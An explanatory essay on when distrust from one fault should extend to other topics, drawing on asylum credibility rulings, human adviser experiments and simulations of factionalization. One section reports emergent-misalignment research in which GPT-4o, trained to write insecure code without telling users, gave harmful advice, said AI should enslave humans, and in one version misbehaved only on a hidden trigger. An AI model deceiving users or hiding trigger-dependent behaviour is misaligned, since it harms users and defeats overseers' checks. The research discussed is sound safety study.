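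Even someone who exaggerates may be telling the truth about what matters. Posner points out that if the police had arrested Kadia three times instead of six, and beaten him without pouring burning rubber on his back, he could still have good reason to fear going home.

A more recent case, *Singh v. Garland* (Bea, 2024), depended on whether distrust should carry over from one subject to another. Ranjit Singh had claimed that members of a rival political party in India had beaten him. An immigration judge didn't believe him, partly because he testified that a doctor had treated him at home, but his medical records showed a hospital stay of over a week. Years later, Singh asked to reopen his case on new grounds, saying that the police had threatened his family because he supported protests against new farming laws. The Board of Immigration Appeals dismissed his new statement because of the earlier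 finding that he wasn't credible.

The Ninth Circuit ruled that the Board couldn't do this when the new facts were so unlike the old ones. Under its rules, immigration judges may reject all of someone's testimony because of one "material and conscious falsehood", but the Board must accept new facts in a request like Singh's unless they are inherently unbelievable. This second rule is partly about fairness, since the Board decides these requests without a hearing. It would be too generous as a way of estimating the truth, because a finding that someone lied about one beating is surely some evidence about whether his next claim is true.

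In an earlier case, *Greenwood v. Garland*, the same court let the Board rely on an old finding about the applicant's identity. He had used several false names and a fraudulent passport. A lie about identity casts doubt on almost anything a person says about their own life, so there is more reason to let such a finding carry over.

### When a fault spreads through an AI model

Training can accidentally give an AI model a general tendency to mislead people, even if it isn't obvious that a model can have integrity. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it gave harmful advice or said that AI should enslave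 humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

Whether the problem spread depended on the reason for the insecure code. It did not spread when the researchers used the same code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a security class. Only the original examples showed an assistant deceiving someone. Courts draw a similar line between lies and mistakes, but they use it to decide what an observer should conclude, while this result concerns what a model learns from its training.

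The retrained model still answered most questions normally, and the 20% rate came from questions the researchers had selected. Even at that rate, someone who asked five unrelated questions would see no misaligned answer about a third of the time. In another version of the experiment, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a certain trigger, so no one could tell from its good answers without the trigger how it would behave with it.

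Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. A model's internal activity in response to a question before the narrow training helped them predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also found that the training changed the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on the unrelated test questions, which may help explain why the misalignment spreads.

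These experiments show that a fault on one topic can cause faults on others. They don't show how often assistants that write unsafe code also mislead people about other things, which is what a user who catches an assistant writing such code needs to know. Most unsafe code probably comes from lack of skill, and in those cases the two-part model implies little carry-over. Misaligned answers also aren't necessarily false, so users can't work out from the 20% figure how far to lower their trust in what the model says about history.

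### When a fault stays on one subject

Developers can also give a model a fault that is meant to affect only one subject. In January 2025, the testing company Promptfoo gave DeepSeek's R1 model 1,360 prompts on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, and reported in *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* that the model refused about 85% of them. R1 was one of the best models at mathematics at the time, so it would have been a mistake to distrust its algebra because it wouldn't discuss the Tiananmen Square protests.

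Promptfoo chose these prompts because they were sensitive, so 85% isn't the refusal rate for politics in general. A refusal is also easy to notice, so a model that gave slanted answers to the same questions would be more dangerous. Testing a model on algebra wouldn't reveal that slant, or a bias that was only about its own developer.

A fault like this follows the developer's interests or legal obligations, which don't correspond to ordinary topic boundaries. An economic question about Taiwan's chip industry could face the same restrictions as a question about Taiwan's status. It therefore helps to consider both the topic and who would gain from a wrong answer when deciding how far to extend distrust.

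### When distrust spreads too far

People sometimes treat disagreement as evidence of incompetence. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, had Americans sort coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". No rule connected a shape's appearance to its label, so nobody could learn the task. Participants also answered political questions, and for both tasks they saw the answers of four advisers, which they believed were other people but were computer programs. Two advisers agreed with the participant on 80% of the political questions and two on 20%. In each pair, one adviser labelled 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%.

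Participants saw each adviser classify 20 shapes, with feedback. They then chose which of two advisers to consult for each of 120 new shapes.

| Adviser | Share of choices (first experiment) | Share of choices (second experiment) | Rated skill at shapes, out of 100 (first) | Rated skill at shapes, out of 100 (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, 80% accurate | 33% | 33% | 75 | 72 |
| Like-minded, 50% accurate | 30% | 27% | 69 | 67 |
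| Opposed, 80% accurate | 24% | 23% | 63 | 62 |
| Opposed, 50% accurate | 13% | 18% | 56 | 58 |

In both experiments, people rated the like-minded adviser who was right only half the time as better at shapes than the accurate adviser who disagreed with them about politics. They also consulted the like-minded one more often, but this difference was statistically significant only in the first experiment (p = 0.038, versus 0.11 in the second).

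Based on their accuracy rates, the advisers people chose were right about 67% of the time on average. Choosing at random would have given 65%, and always choosing an accurate adviser when one was available would have given 75%. People therefore lost most of the possible benefit of knowing who was good at shapes.

Participants could reasonably have started with a little more trust in people who shared their views, but that shouldn't have mattered much after 20 shapes. If their initial expectations carried the weight of ten observations, they would have had to expect the like-minded adviser to be 60 percentage points more accurate to prefer one who got 10 out of 20 right to one with opposing views who got 16. This is much clearer evidence of excessive carry-over than the experiments with AI assistants provide, because participants had seen each adviser's record on the same task they needed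 help with.

Marks and colleagues suggest a halo effect as the explanation, in which liking someone for one reason makes them seem better at other things. Forgetting may also have contributed, since participants had to keep track of four advisers on two tasks. Only participants who could reliably say which advisers were more similar to them went on to the second stage (97 of 154 in the first experiment and 101 of 186 in the second), so the results may not apply to people who pay less attention to these similarities. The experiments tested political disagreement, which is a weaker reason for distrust than seeing an adviser tell a deliberate lie.

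Distrust can do more damage in a group, where people depend on each other's evidence. Weatherall and O'Connor (2020), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, simulated this with agents who want to learn the truth about two unrelated questions. For each question, the agents choose between an old option that works half the time and a new one that might be better or worse. The new one is in fact better. The simulation repeats these steps until beliefs settle:

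1. Each agent starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new option is better for each question.
2. Those who think the new option is better try it several times. The others stick with the old one and learn nothing new themselves.
3. Everyone sees everyone else's results and updates their beliefs, giving less credence to results from agents whose beliefs differ from their own.

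If p is how likely an agent thought a result was before hearing of it, then the agent's confidence afterwards that it really happened is

1 − d × m × (1 − p), or zero if that is negative

Here m is the general level of mistrust and d is the distance between the two agents' beliefs across both questions. If their beliefs differ by x on one question and y on the other, d = √(x² + y²).

Suppose Ann and Bob are both 90% confident that a new crop is better, but Ann is 90% confident that a new vaccine is better and Bob only 10%. The distance between them is 0.8. If m is 1.5 and Ann thought Bob's crop result was 75% likely before he reported it, his report lowers her confidence that it happened to 1 − 0.8 × 1.5 × 0.25, or 70%. In one version of the simulation she then moves her belief in the opposite direction to his evidence, and in another she ignores him. If she had judged him only by his views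 on crops, the distance would have been zero and she would have accepted his result completely.

An agent stops learning from anyone at a distance of 1/m or more, which is about 0.67 in this example. Considering another question can only increase the distance, so agents who judge each other on more questions have more reasons to stop listening.

Weatherall and O'Connor ran the simulation 1,024 times for each combination of settings. When m was below about 0.71, every agent had some influence on every other, and they all ended up agreeing. With more mistrust, groups split into camps with opposite beliefs, and beliefs about the two unrelated questions became more strongly correlated than when agents judged each question separately. An agent's view on vaccines then helped predict its view on crops. The correlation was strongest at moderate mistrust, because very high mistrust produced four camps,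 one for each combination of beliefs.

More mistrust also generally meant fewer true beliefs. Agents who wrongly preferred the old option had stopped testing the new one, so they could learn the truth only from agents they no longer listened to. As mistrust rose, the share of agents with false beliefs in divided groups approached half.

Every agent in the simulation reports its results honestly, so ignoring someone's evidence nearly always does harm. Weatherall and O'Connor acknowledge that mistrust can help when some people spread falsehoods on purpose. They also note that if agents judged each other by the question on which they agreed most, considering more questions might give them more reasons to listen rather than fewer.

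*Rational Factionalization for Agents with Probabilistically Related Beliefs* (Freeborn, 2024) shows that factions can form even among ideally rational agents, if they think different questions are related. Factions in real life therefore don't prove that people distrust each other too broadly. For example, someone who believes that a regulator is corrupt has a reason to doubt both the vaccine and the crop it approved. Whether that reason is good depends on whether the regulator really is corrupt and whether the same people approved both.
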